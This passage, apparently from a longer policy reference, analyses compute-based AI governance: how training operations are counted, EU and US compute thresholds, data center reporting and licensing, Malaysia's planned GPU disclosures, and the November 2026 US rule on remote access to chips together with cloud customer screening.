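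An engineer could make the hardware method partly workable by timing the new machine on a known job, as in the test for H100-equivalents. Training a model of one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations by the formula. If the machine finishes in 1,000 seconds, its effective rate is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 9 × 10²³ operations over 90 days. This result also depends on the job, and the operations are counted with the model method. Developers already do something similar with GPUs when they calculate utilization, usually by dividing the operations a model needs by the number the chips could have done at their peak.

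The model method fails if the training procedure changes as well. The guidelines note that essentially all general-purpose models today learn through successive forward and backward passes. Analog hardware does backward passes badly, and researchers have proposed methods that avoid them. A hypothetical method that ran every token forward twice, with no backward pass, would need four operations per parameter per token, and the example's total would fall to 1.6 × 10²⁵. If the method instead needed 50 forward passes per token, the total would be 4 × 10²⁶. Some proposed machines don't make passes at all, because the circuit settles gradually into a stable state, so there is no number of passes to multiply by.

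So the model method still works when the chips change, but not when the algorithm does. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because parameter and token counts are usually trade secrets, whereas cloud bills can help to check a hardware estimate. The Commission can demand such information, but its officials would still be checking one set of company records against another. Since August 2026 it can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

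### What belongs in the total?

Regulators also have to decide which computation counts as training. The Commission's general principle is that developers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The total excludes computation spent on safety testing, failed experiments and generating publicly accessible text.

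Generated text can add substantially to the operation count. Producing a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter. If the 200-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of practice answers during training, that adds 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer who applied the standard formula only to the original text would leave these out.

The largest exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". The guidelines leave out the computation that trained the parent. Suppose the example model, at 2.4 × 10²⁵, writes 5 trillion tokens of private text for a student with 20 billion parameters:

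- Training the student takes 6 × 20 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations.
- Writing the text takes 2 × 200 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴.

The student's total is 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the EU threshold, although the student may have gained much of the parent's ability.

Entry 4E091 treated this case more strictly. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished text from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations that produced the text. If the other model's parameters were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations that trained it. The student's total under that method is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. This is below the American threshold of 10²⁶, but the EU presumption would apply if the Commission counted the same way.

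One argument for the Commission's choice is that a company that distills someone else's model may not know how much computation went into it. Another is that a strict rule could impose heavy duties on every small model distilled from a large one. But distillation works on any chip, so a developer can use it to make a capable model below the threshold without waiting for new hardware.

### Computation after training

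Inference is a larger omission, since it doesn't count toward any of the thresholds in the table. If a service built on the 200-billion-parameter model produces a trillion tokens a day, at two operations per parameter for each token, it uses 4 × 10²³ operations daily. After 60 days, it has used as much computation as training the model did.

Leaving out inference matters because it can extend what a model can do. Reasoning models solve harder problems by working longer on them, and a developer can also have a model make many attempts and pick the best. In *Beyond Training*, a review from September, Ansari (2026) compares the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that all three use training compute as the trigger and none attaches an obligation to inference. He doesn't cover the California and New York laws, but their thresholds also count only training.

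Once a model above the threshold is in use, EU law requires its developer to track and report serious incidents. But no amount of inference brings a model under the rules.

US officials considered inference and chose not to restrict it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the conditions that the 2025 framework set for data center operators abroad that wanted easier access to chips. Operators needed permission to train a 4E091 model outside a list of trusted countries, but they could sell access to models and rent out chips for inference. Officials would restrict these services only if they also restricted them inside the United States.

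Ansari describes four ways around a training threshold, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model that is already trained, or use unusually large amounts of computation at inference. The EU guidelines partly close the first three, because a developer who builds on existing parameters has to count the computation that trained them. They don't address the fourth. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design and perhaps only 10²⁴ in another that compensates with more computation at inference. How much training computation inference can replace surely varies by task. Extra attempts help most where someone can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

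### Is a crude count worth keeping?

In 2024, Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that they are shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and risk. More computation doesn't reliably make a model more dangerous, and the danger also depends heavily on how people use the model after training. If Hooker is right, a threshold like 10²⁵ mostly measures how much a developer spent.

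Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds that same year, but only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would choose safety measures based on other evidence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start training. He concedes that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these only after training or even after release. A high threshold also spares small companies, because only a few firms can afford to reach it.

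Later defenders of thresholds concede more. Ansari reports that Pistillo and co-authors want capability tests and post-release monitoring alongside any threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools." It recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

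Hooker objects mainly to treating compute as a measure of risk, and a filter doesn't have to be one, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than catching a harmless one, which only gives the developer some extra paperwork. A dangerous model that the filter misses may never get the closer look from outside the company that Heim and Koessler want. Distillation and heavy use of inference both cause misses, so they weaken the case for compute as the only filter much more than the case for using it at all. Belfield says his own proposals would be "much less motivating" if more computation stopped bringing more ability or if algorithms improved a great deal.

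### Has the EU moved its threshold?

Ansari notes in his earlier paper on hardware that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months, which puts more models above a fixed threshold. Better training methods also let some models stay below the threshold even though they are as capable as models above it. Raising the threshold reduces the number of models it covers, but it also leaves more of the capable ones out.

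Ansari describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues for the EU to raise its threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, and review it regularly. At one doubling every six months, the computation used to train frontier models grows tenfold in about 20 months, so without the reviews the new threshold would soon be out of date.

To solve this, Entry 4E091 set a threshold that could rise automatically. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the best published methods would need to match the most capable model whose parameters were freely available. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, the effective threshold was 3 × 10²⁶. To provide certainty, the threshold would not fall when methods improved. But the exemption depended on widely used benchmarks, so officials would have had to judge capability to apply a rule about compute.

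The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the AI Act. According to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April it had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. That month, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Ansari's September review still lists 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

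Until the compute threshold changes, the Commission can use some judgment case by case by designating models on other criteria. Its power to pass delegated acts covers the thresholds and the accompanying benchmarks and indicators, but Article 51 doesn't mention the definition of a floating-point operation, which is in Article 3. The Commission could revise its guidelines to count integer operations one for one, but guidelines can't overrule the Act, and a developer with a large fine at stake could ask a court to apply the definition as written.

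## Would data center licensing and reporting still work?

Outsiders struggle to check a developer's estimate of training compute. They can check a data center more easily because it is a building with a power supply and an owner. Officials can also act on a data center before anyone trains a model there.

A reporting duty requires a data center's owner to tell the government what it has or plans to build, but the owner can proceed without waiting for a response. A licensing rule requires the owner to get permission before building the site, connecting it to the grid, receiving chips or serving certain customers. Inspections let officials check whether reports and applications are accurate. New chips can undermine reporting if owners can't tell whether the duty applies to them, licensing if owners no longer need what the government can withhold, and inspections if officials can't interpret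 what they find.

### Clusters that reach 10²⁰ operations per second

Besides its rule on models, Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The provisional threshold covered any set of machines in a single data center with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and a combined theoretical peak of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

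In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would notify the agency of any cluster or training run above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the agency's questions. The agency estimated that zero to 15 companies then exceeded the thresholds.

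The proposal kept the figure of 10²⁰ but, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) points out, tripled the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so two buildings with fast enough cables between them could count as one cluster. As in the export rating, a multiply-accumulate counted as two operations, and the extra speed from skipping zeros didn't count.

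The agency didn't say how many bits long an operation had to be. The number of chips that reach 10²⁰ operations per second depends on that choice:

| Operations counted | Nvidia H100s | Nvidia B200s (the next generation) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 44,000 |
| 8-bit | 51,000 | 22,000 |
| 4-bit | No such mode | 11,000 |

A company with 75,000 H100s would have to report them if 8-bit operations counted, but not if only 16-bit ones did. Its lawyers could cite the words "for AI training" and argue that the company trains in 16 bits. The agency could reply that the rule refers to a "theoretical maximum", which suggests the fastest mode, and that developers had begun to train large models mostly in 8 bits. For the B200, the choice of precision changes the number of chips that triggers reporting by a factor of four.

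The agency had already addressed this problem eleven months earlier with TPP, which accounts for bit length. At 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations per second is a TPP of 1.6 billion, or about 101,000 H100s in either mode. A threshold in TPP would have solved the problem for these chips, but not for analog ones.

The network condition is also ambiguous. If each chip in an eight-chip server has its own link of 200 gigabits per second, the server has 1,600 in all, and the proposal doesn't specify which figure to compare with 300. Google groups its Ironwood TPUs into "pods" of up to 9,216 chips and rates a full pod at about 4.25 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations per second. Three pods together exceed the threshold, but they count as one cluster only if the links between them are fast enough. Inside a pod, the chips communicate over Google's own links, and a lawyer could dispute whether those are "data center networking".

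Even on the strictest reading, the trigger misses some sites that could train a frontier model. A cluster of 40,000 H100s would not be reportable in either mode, but at 40% utilization it would need only about 73 days to do 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which American rules on models begin to apply. The proposal partly made up for this, because the developer would still have to report the training run.

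The agency had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defense. The act lets the president demand records and inspect "premises or property", so officials would have had a legal basis for checking reports on site.

### Buildings that draw 500 kilowatts or more

Some laws set the threshold by electrical power instead. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires reports from data centers whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators report each site's location, floor area, installed power, data traffic, and energy and water use to a European database. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The directive's purpose is to save energy, so it doesn't require operators to report their accelerators.

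The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead aims to protect essential services from attacks and failures. As introduced in November 2025, it would cover data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the operator runs the site only for its own organization. Operators would have to register with a regulator, manage security risks and report serious incidents.

These thresholds are low compared with the trigger in the executive order. The table converts each one at about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, which includes the rest of the server but not cooling.

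| Trigger | Equivalent in H100s | Power of the servers |
|---|---|---|
| EU reporting | 390 | 0.5 MW |
| UK bill, general | 780 | 1 MW |
| UK bill, own use only | 7,800 | 10 MW |
| Executive Order 14110, counting 16-bit operations | 101,000 | 129 MW |

A regulator needs a meter or an equipment list with wattages to apply a power trigger. The trigger works the same way whether the machines calculate with 4-bit integers, voltages or light, so an owner can't avoid it by switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips.

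A power trigger also covers many buildings that have nothing to do with AI. A thousand ordinary servers drawing 500 watts each reach the EU threshold without any accelerators, and they may be processing payments or storing photographs. A regulator could exempt most ordinary data centers by raising the threshold to 100 megawatts, but that would also exempt a site with 75,000 H100s.

The amount of AI work a site can do also depends on how efficient its chips are. If a site draws 50 megawatts and 40 of them reach H100 servers, it has about 31,000 chips and a peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second, less than a third of the threshold in the executive order. With chips that do ten times as much work per unit of energy, the same site would have a peak about three times the threshold. A government can therefore use a power trigger to decide which sites to examine, but not to measure how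 much AI work they can do.

### Malaysia's plan to count GPUs and megawatts

On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government also wants to know each site's location, its operator and the hyperscalers (the largest general cloud companies) behind it. The Digital Ministry is drafting the law and expects to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

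The government's immediate concern is smuggling. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and then shipped them abroad. Comparing the two disclosures could help expose this. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s, the chips and their servers should draw about 13 megawatts at full load, so officials should question a site that never draws more than 4 megawatts.

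The operator may have a good explanation for a low reading, however. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that chips don't necessarily draw their rated power and may be installed long after they are imported. A high reading doesn't prove that the chips are there either, because ordinary servers also use electricity. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable checks would require physical inventories or a way to track individual processors. Johari has not said whether operators must report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials will inspect sites.

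Malaysia also plans to charge operators for all the capacity they reserve, so an operator that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for 100. Reserved capacity is a poor guide to how much is in use. The country's 117 data center projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), but only 55 have begun operating. The charge would give operators a reason to release capacity they don't expect to need, which should bring reserved capacity closer to actual use.

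Johari later narrowed the other half of the plan, the disclosure duty, to cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. The Malaysian count would therefore depend on which chips the US decides to control and on how the final law defines "GPU". If the term has its technical meaning, an operator could import any number of TPUs without declaring them. The count would also exclude optical processors outside the US list, although the site's electricity figure would still include their consumption.

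Some operators may not know what to declare. In colocation, a data center rents out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times, says colocation operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing capacity. But they know how much electricity each tenant uses, since they normally charge for it.

### Permission to connect and permission to receive chips

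Texas's pause on grid approvals in 2026 shows how a government can hold up a data center without knowing what chips it will house. A grid operator has to find 200 megawatts for a site whether it contains GPUs or optical processors. But such a pause also delays data centers that have nothing to do with AI, and it has less effect on developers that can generate their own electricity, such as with gas turbines. It also gives officials little control over sites that are already connected.

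US export officials have used access to chips instead. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a scheme for approving data centers abroad. The scheme extended an existing program that lets suppliers ship certain goods to an approved foreign company without a separate license for each shipment, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). To qualify, a data center had to pass a review that included its physical security and cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024). It also had to file reports and could move the chips within the country only to another of its authorized locations.

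In January 2025 the agency split the scheme into "universal" and "national" approvals, because one data center may involve several companies. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) says different parties may own the building, guard it, own the computing equipment, protect its software and use the computing power. The universal approval let a company from the United States or certain allied countries build data centers in most of the world, provided it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in those countries and put no more than 7% in any one other country, such as Malaysia. The national approval covered specified locations up to a specified size.

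If a company's chips were all the same, an inspector could check the 75% and 7% limits by counting them. A company with several kinds would need a TPP for each, and chips that weren't on the control list wouldn't count toward the limits. The scheme also offered nothing to data centers that bought their chips from Huawei, so their owners had no reason to submit to an American security review.

The agency never enforced the rule behind the split, and in November 2026 it abolished approvals for data centers but kept the older general program. It still uses prior approval in some cases. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new license requirement for chips going to the United Arab Emirates that exempts transactions involving only certain preapproved entities.

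The November rule also requires a foreign data center to get a license if it uses controlled US chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Data centers that were already doing so had 90 days from November 19 to get one. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

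The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a single system. Three sites with 300 H100s each, serving one Chinese company, would together provide about 14 million TPP and need a license. On paper, this stops operators from avoiding the license by splitting chips across sites. But WilmerHale describes the total as the sum of the advanced chips and listed equipment. If so, an operator could offer a Chinese company 700 H100s, at 11 million TPP, along with 5,000 chips rated just below the list's lower limit. The unlisted chips would add another 8 million TPP but wouldn't count toward the 12 million TPP license threshold.

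WilmerHale also doubts whether the agency has the power to enforce all of this. The agency used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. If a court ruled against the agency, the license requirement could fail even for data centers with Nvidia chips.

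None of these American rules requires a license simply to run a large AI cluster. The 2024 approvals covered receiving chips, and the November rule covers exports and service to particular companies.

### Moving clusters into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go much further. Countries would move large clusters of AI chips into sites where the treaty's inspectors could monitor them. Chip production and permitted uses of AI would continue. Scher and colleagues also consider a stricter alternative, in which countries would stop making new chips, destroy existing ones or both.

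Here "large" means more computing power than 16 H100s. Two servers with eight H100s each together draw about 20 kilowatts, 4% of the level that triggers reporting in the EU, so electricity use would not reveal a cluster at the limit. Governments would have to find such clusters through sales records, declarations and tip-offs.

Several steps therefore require a list of known chips. Officials need to know which products to look for in sales records, and they need each chip's rating in H100-equivalents to decide whether a cluster is above the limit. An unfamiliar chip won't have a rating. An earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), lists the difficulty of defining AI chips among the factors in deciding what to monitor, along with better algorithms and distributed training.

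Once the machines are inside a monitored building, inspectors can do more without a list. They can count and seal machines of any kind, film the doors and check that no one has added a cable. But monitoring what the machines compute still depends on the type of chip if it relies on security features the manufacturer built in. Scher and colleagues accept that current technology probably has weaknesses that would let owners bypass monitoring. Mature hardware mechanisms could eventually let inspectors monitor chips remotely, but each new type of chip would need its own version.

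Scher and colleagues also say that verifying whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing something dangerous, such as research toward superintelligence. In August 2025, they judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for such work to matter much. That judgment becomes less reliable as models improve, and inspectors then need to understand inference as well as detect training, regardless of which chips are used.

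The draft would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, which might make a military or intelligence agency more willing to accept it. Other countries could see the different treatment as unfair. Lighter monitoring also creates a technical risk, because a sensitive site is a likely place for a government to keep an unusual chip that it doesn't want to describe to foreigners.

### The triggers under each change of chips

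The table applies this reference's four hardware changes to the site rules above. The entries assume that owners comply unless they say otherwise.

| Trigger | Different digital accelerators | Low precision, analog or optical | Chips outside US reach | Small or scattered sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of 10²⁰ operations per second | Works, with doubts about network links | Unclear bit length; no agreed rate for analog | Works | Misses small sites; may cover linked ones |
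| Electrical power | Works | Works, but a megawatt may mean far more computing | Works | Misses sites below the threshold |
| Imports of controlled GPUs | May miss TPUs | Depends on the US list | Misses chips not under US control | Works only at declared sites |
| Approval to receive US chips | Works | Depends on the US list | Fails | Works while the chips are on the list |
| Approval to connect to the grid | Works | Works | Works | Little effect on small loads |
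| Monitored sites above 16 H100-equivalents | Works once each chip has a rating | Needs a new test | Works if the country making the chips takes part | Covers small clusters but may not find them |

Rules based on electrical power or grid approval would work best if developers change chips, and worst if they no longer need large sites. Lowering the thresholds would cover smaller sites, but a power threshold of 20 kilowatts, low enough to cover the treaty's 16 H100s, would also cover the server rooms of many hospitals and universities. The treaty's limit could work at that size because it applies only to AI chips, which means the treaty needs a list of those chips.

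A government could combine these triggers, for example by using electrical power to identify large sites and then requiring their operators to describe all their computing equipment, not just GPUs or controlled chips. An operator with an optical machine would then have to report it even if neither the operator nor the government could say how many operations per second it performs. No law discussed in this section does this. Malaysia's plan comes closest, but its equipment question covers only controlled GPUs.

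### What an inspector can see without knowing the chip

Suppose an inspector enters a 50-megawatt building and finds 4,000 machines of a kind she has never seen. She can measure how much electricity they draw and compare it with the operator's report. She can count the machines, check who owns them, and follow the cables to see whether the machines form one system or many. If she returns in six months, she can tell whether the operator has added machines or rewired them.

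The inspector can't tell the hardware's computing rate from any of this. She could run a known job and time it, as in the test for H100-equivalents, but on unfamiliar hardware she would need the operator's help. An operator who wanted a low rating could write slow software for the test. To prevent this, she would need her own experts or the manufacturer's cooperation.

An inspector could not easily tell training from inference. On today's GPU clusters, thousands of chips often exchange data at regular intervals during training, while a public chatbot exchanges more data with outside users. The inspector could look for these patterns in network traffic or electricity use without reading the data. But a training method that needs less communication would make the training pattern harder to detect, and reasoning models generate large amounts of text during training, which makes part of a training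 run look like inference.

A meter is more useful for checking that machines are off. If the operator has agreed to stop work, the inspector can compare the site's electricity use with what she recorded when the same 4,000 machines were busy. A fall from 50 megawatts to 2 shows that most of them have stopped, and she can tell this without knowing what they compute or how fast. She must still check that the operator has no hidden generator and has not moved the work to another building.

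## Would screening cloud customers still work?

If a developer moves its work to another building and rents machines there, the owner of those machines has to bill a customer, and customer screening uses that relationship. Banks must check who their clients are before handling their money, a duty called "know your customer" (KYC). In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out AI computing power.

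Screening has two advantages over controlling chip sales. A provider can suspend a customer at any time, whereas a seller can't recall a chip it has shipped. A provider can also limit how many chips a customer rents, for example by renting 50 to a foreign university but refusing it 5,000. In November 2026 the United States adopted a rule that makes foreign data centers screen their customers, although it is legally still a chip export rule.

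### From opening an account to closing it

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a cloud provider for 4,000 H100s for 60 days.

The provider first identifies the company and its owners, using company registers, payment details and the directors' identity documents. Ownership can be hard to trace. If a Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the Singapore company, the group's economic share is 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The group still controls the Singapore company because it has a majority at both levels.

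Next, the provider records what the customer rents. It needs most of this information for its invoices anyway. Renting 4,000 chips for 60 days, for example, comes to 5.76 million chip-hours.

The cloud provider then has to decide whether the order is large enough to flag. Egan and Heim want a "dynamic" compute threshold, which officials would adjust to cover frontier development but not other customers. This step depends most on hardware, because 4,000 slow chips may matter less than 400 fast ones.

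If the order is over the threshold, the provider reports it to the government. It may also have to refuse the order or cut the customer off later. Anyone who controls the machines can do this, whatever chips are in them. But developers save copies of a model during training, so a customer that loses its account can resume training with another provider unless the first one warns somebody.

### What a provider knows and what it has to infer

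*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that besides keeping records, cloud providers could secure AI systems, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them. It also argues that providers can estimate how much compute a job has used, and whether it is training or inference, mostly from information they already have and without reading the customer's data.

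The provider can use the invoice alone to calculate an upper limit on the Singapore company's computation. The 4,000 H100s could do at most 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days at 16 bits, or 4.1 × 10²⁵ at 8 bits. The provider can therefore rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations on these machines, but not one above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At 40% utilization and 16 bits, the total would be 8.2 × 10²⁴, just below that threshold.

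To narrow the range, the provider needs to know how hard the chips worked. It may be able to read counters on the chips, but many large customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which the provider runs no software. The provider can still measure these machines' electricity use and the traffic through its network switches.

A cloud provider would also have to judge from patterns of use whether a customer is doing training or inference, as an inspector would, but the provider has the advantage of seeing the order first. A customer that wants thousands of chips in one building, connected by the fastest available links, for two months without a break is probably training a large model. A chatbot company can spread its work over smaller groups of chips, and its use rises and falls with the time of day. Customers can disguise these patterns with dummy traffic or by mixing jobs, though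 this wastes computing time they have paid for.

| Information | Source | With an unfamiliar chip |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, owners, payments | Contracts and registers | Unchanged |
| Number of machines and hours | Billing | Unchanged |
| Electricity used | Meters | Unchanged, but says less about the work done |
| Maximum possible operations | Chip count × peak rate | Needs a rating |
| Share of the peak achieved | Counters on the chip | May be unavailable |
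| Training or inference | Orders, network traffic, power use | Patterns may differ |

If the Singapore company rented 4,000 optical machines instead, the provider would have a ceiling only if it knew how fast they were. It would probably have some idea, since customers seldom rent a machine without knowing how long their jobs will take. A regulator could use commercial speed tests to set a threshold, as long as the provider had no reason to understate the results.

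### The proposal of January 2024

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American providers of cloud infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of the people who owned or controlled them. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. The rule covered any service that provided "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which customers could run their own software, so it would have applied to any kind of computer, including optical processors.

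The proposal also required providers to report foreign customers whose work could produce a large AI model potentially usable in malicious cyber activity. This requirement did depend on hardware, because it used the compute thresholds in Executive Order 14110.

The department did not finalize the proposal before President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, the legal basis for the AI reports. The revocation did not by itself remove the legal basis for the identity checks, which rested on an earlier order about malicious cyber activity that Trump had signed at the end of his first term.

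### What section 744.24 requires

Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries, and data centers in Southeast Asia grew to serve them (National Law Review, 2026). The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 responds to this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it wants to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipments.

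Section 744.24, which the rule added to the US export regulations, applies the limit of 12 million TPP to sellers as well as data centers. Anyone who knows that listed chips, or servers containing them, will go to a data center above the limit needs a license to export them, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. Only service to "covered" companies counts toward the limit. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or one of 19 other countries under US arms embargoes.

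"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The seller must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether covered persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the agency presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Holland & Knight read this duty as covering control as well as ownership, which would matter for a company like the one in Singapore.

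Even when a sale needs no license, the seller must tell the recipient that a later change of use may require one. According to the National Law Review, a data center in Thailand that buys 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese customers would itself need authorization if it rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company a year later.

A provider sometimes has to know more than who its customer is. The rule also covers customers from other countries if they train models for a covered company or supply models to one. Suppose a French start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to run a model that it sells to a company in Beijing. The Norwegian provider's invoices show a French customer with French owners. To find the Beijing company, the provider has to ask the start-up who buys its model.

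An exclusion for "commercial recommender systems" covers systems that rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and video apps do, but not systems that generate new content. No license is needed if covered companies use the computing power exclusively for such a recommender and the exporter files a report. Because the definition depends on how the machines are used, it works on any chip, but a provider can't tell from an invoice whether a customer meets it. Some companies now build recommenders with much the same designs as language models, and a customer could run a recommender by day and train a chatbot at night. The provider would have to rely on the customer's word or look more closely at what the customer is running.

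The 90-day deadline for existing services falls on February 17, 2027. Under the rule, data centers that miss it "face future export restrictions" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift. The penalty would also be a loss of supply, which matters much less to a data center that can buy its next chips from Huawei.

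### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

The National Law Review divides the limit by the TPP of several chips:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The B300's figure comes from its 4-bit mode. At 8 bits it is about as fast as a B200, so a customer that trains in 8 bits reaches the limit with a third less usable computing power on B300s than on B200s, even though both chips come from the same manufacturer.

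The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 758 H100s would do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, slightly less than the EU's threshold for a single model. Reaching 10²⁶ would take them more than ten years. The abandoned diffusion framework of 2025 would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. In May 2025, the agency had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 7,700 H100s. A low limit makes more sense if officials also worry about fine-tuning, inference and military uses, none of which requires a frontier-sized cluster.

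TPP is a rate, so the threshold depends on how much capacity a customer can use at once, regardless of how long they use it. A Chinese company exceeds it by renting 1,000 H100s for a day (24,000 chip-hours) but not by renting 750 for a year (6.6 million chip-hours).

It is also unclear whether an operator must count small customers together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building, for a total of 15.8 million TPP. The text quoted in the National Law Review refers to access for "companies", which suggests that the operator should add them together. Another summary in the National Law Review refers to access for "a company", and on that reading none of the ten would count.

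A single customer can also divide its order. If it rents 750 H100s from each of 20 providers, it has 15,000 chips and 237 million TPP, but each provider is below the limit. The rule treats data centers as "linked" if they have a digital connection, so any provider whose site the customer connects to the others may need a license. But each provider sees only its own 750 chips. An authority would need records from all 20 to detect the whole order, and the rule's reporting duties do not cover ordinary rentals.

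Section 744.24 covers foreign data centers with listed chips. It doesn't cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them, so a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify that customer, whatever kind of chip the provider used.

### Does the agency have the authority?

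BIS advised in 2009 that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies built cloud businesses around that advice.

The agency can reply that section 744.24 still regulates chips. Export law has long let officials require a license because of how the buyer will use a product, and running a cloud service for Chinese companies is a use. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments but weaker for chips already installed. For those, the agency treats a change of use as an "in-country transfer", even though the machines haven't moved and may have the same owner. Under that reading, signing up a new cloud customer could count as a transfer of hardware. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote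 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as extending export controls to services provided through the use of items.

Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the agency supported. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The act would let the agency regulate foreign persons' remote access, over the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to US export rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Opponents of the rule can cite the agency's support for the bill as evidence that it lacked this power, though supporters can answer that Congress sometimes confirms powers an agency already has.

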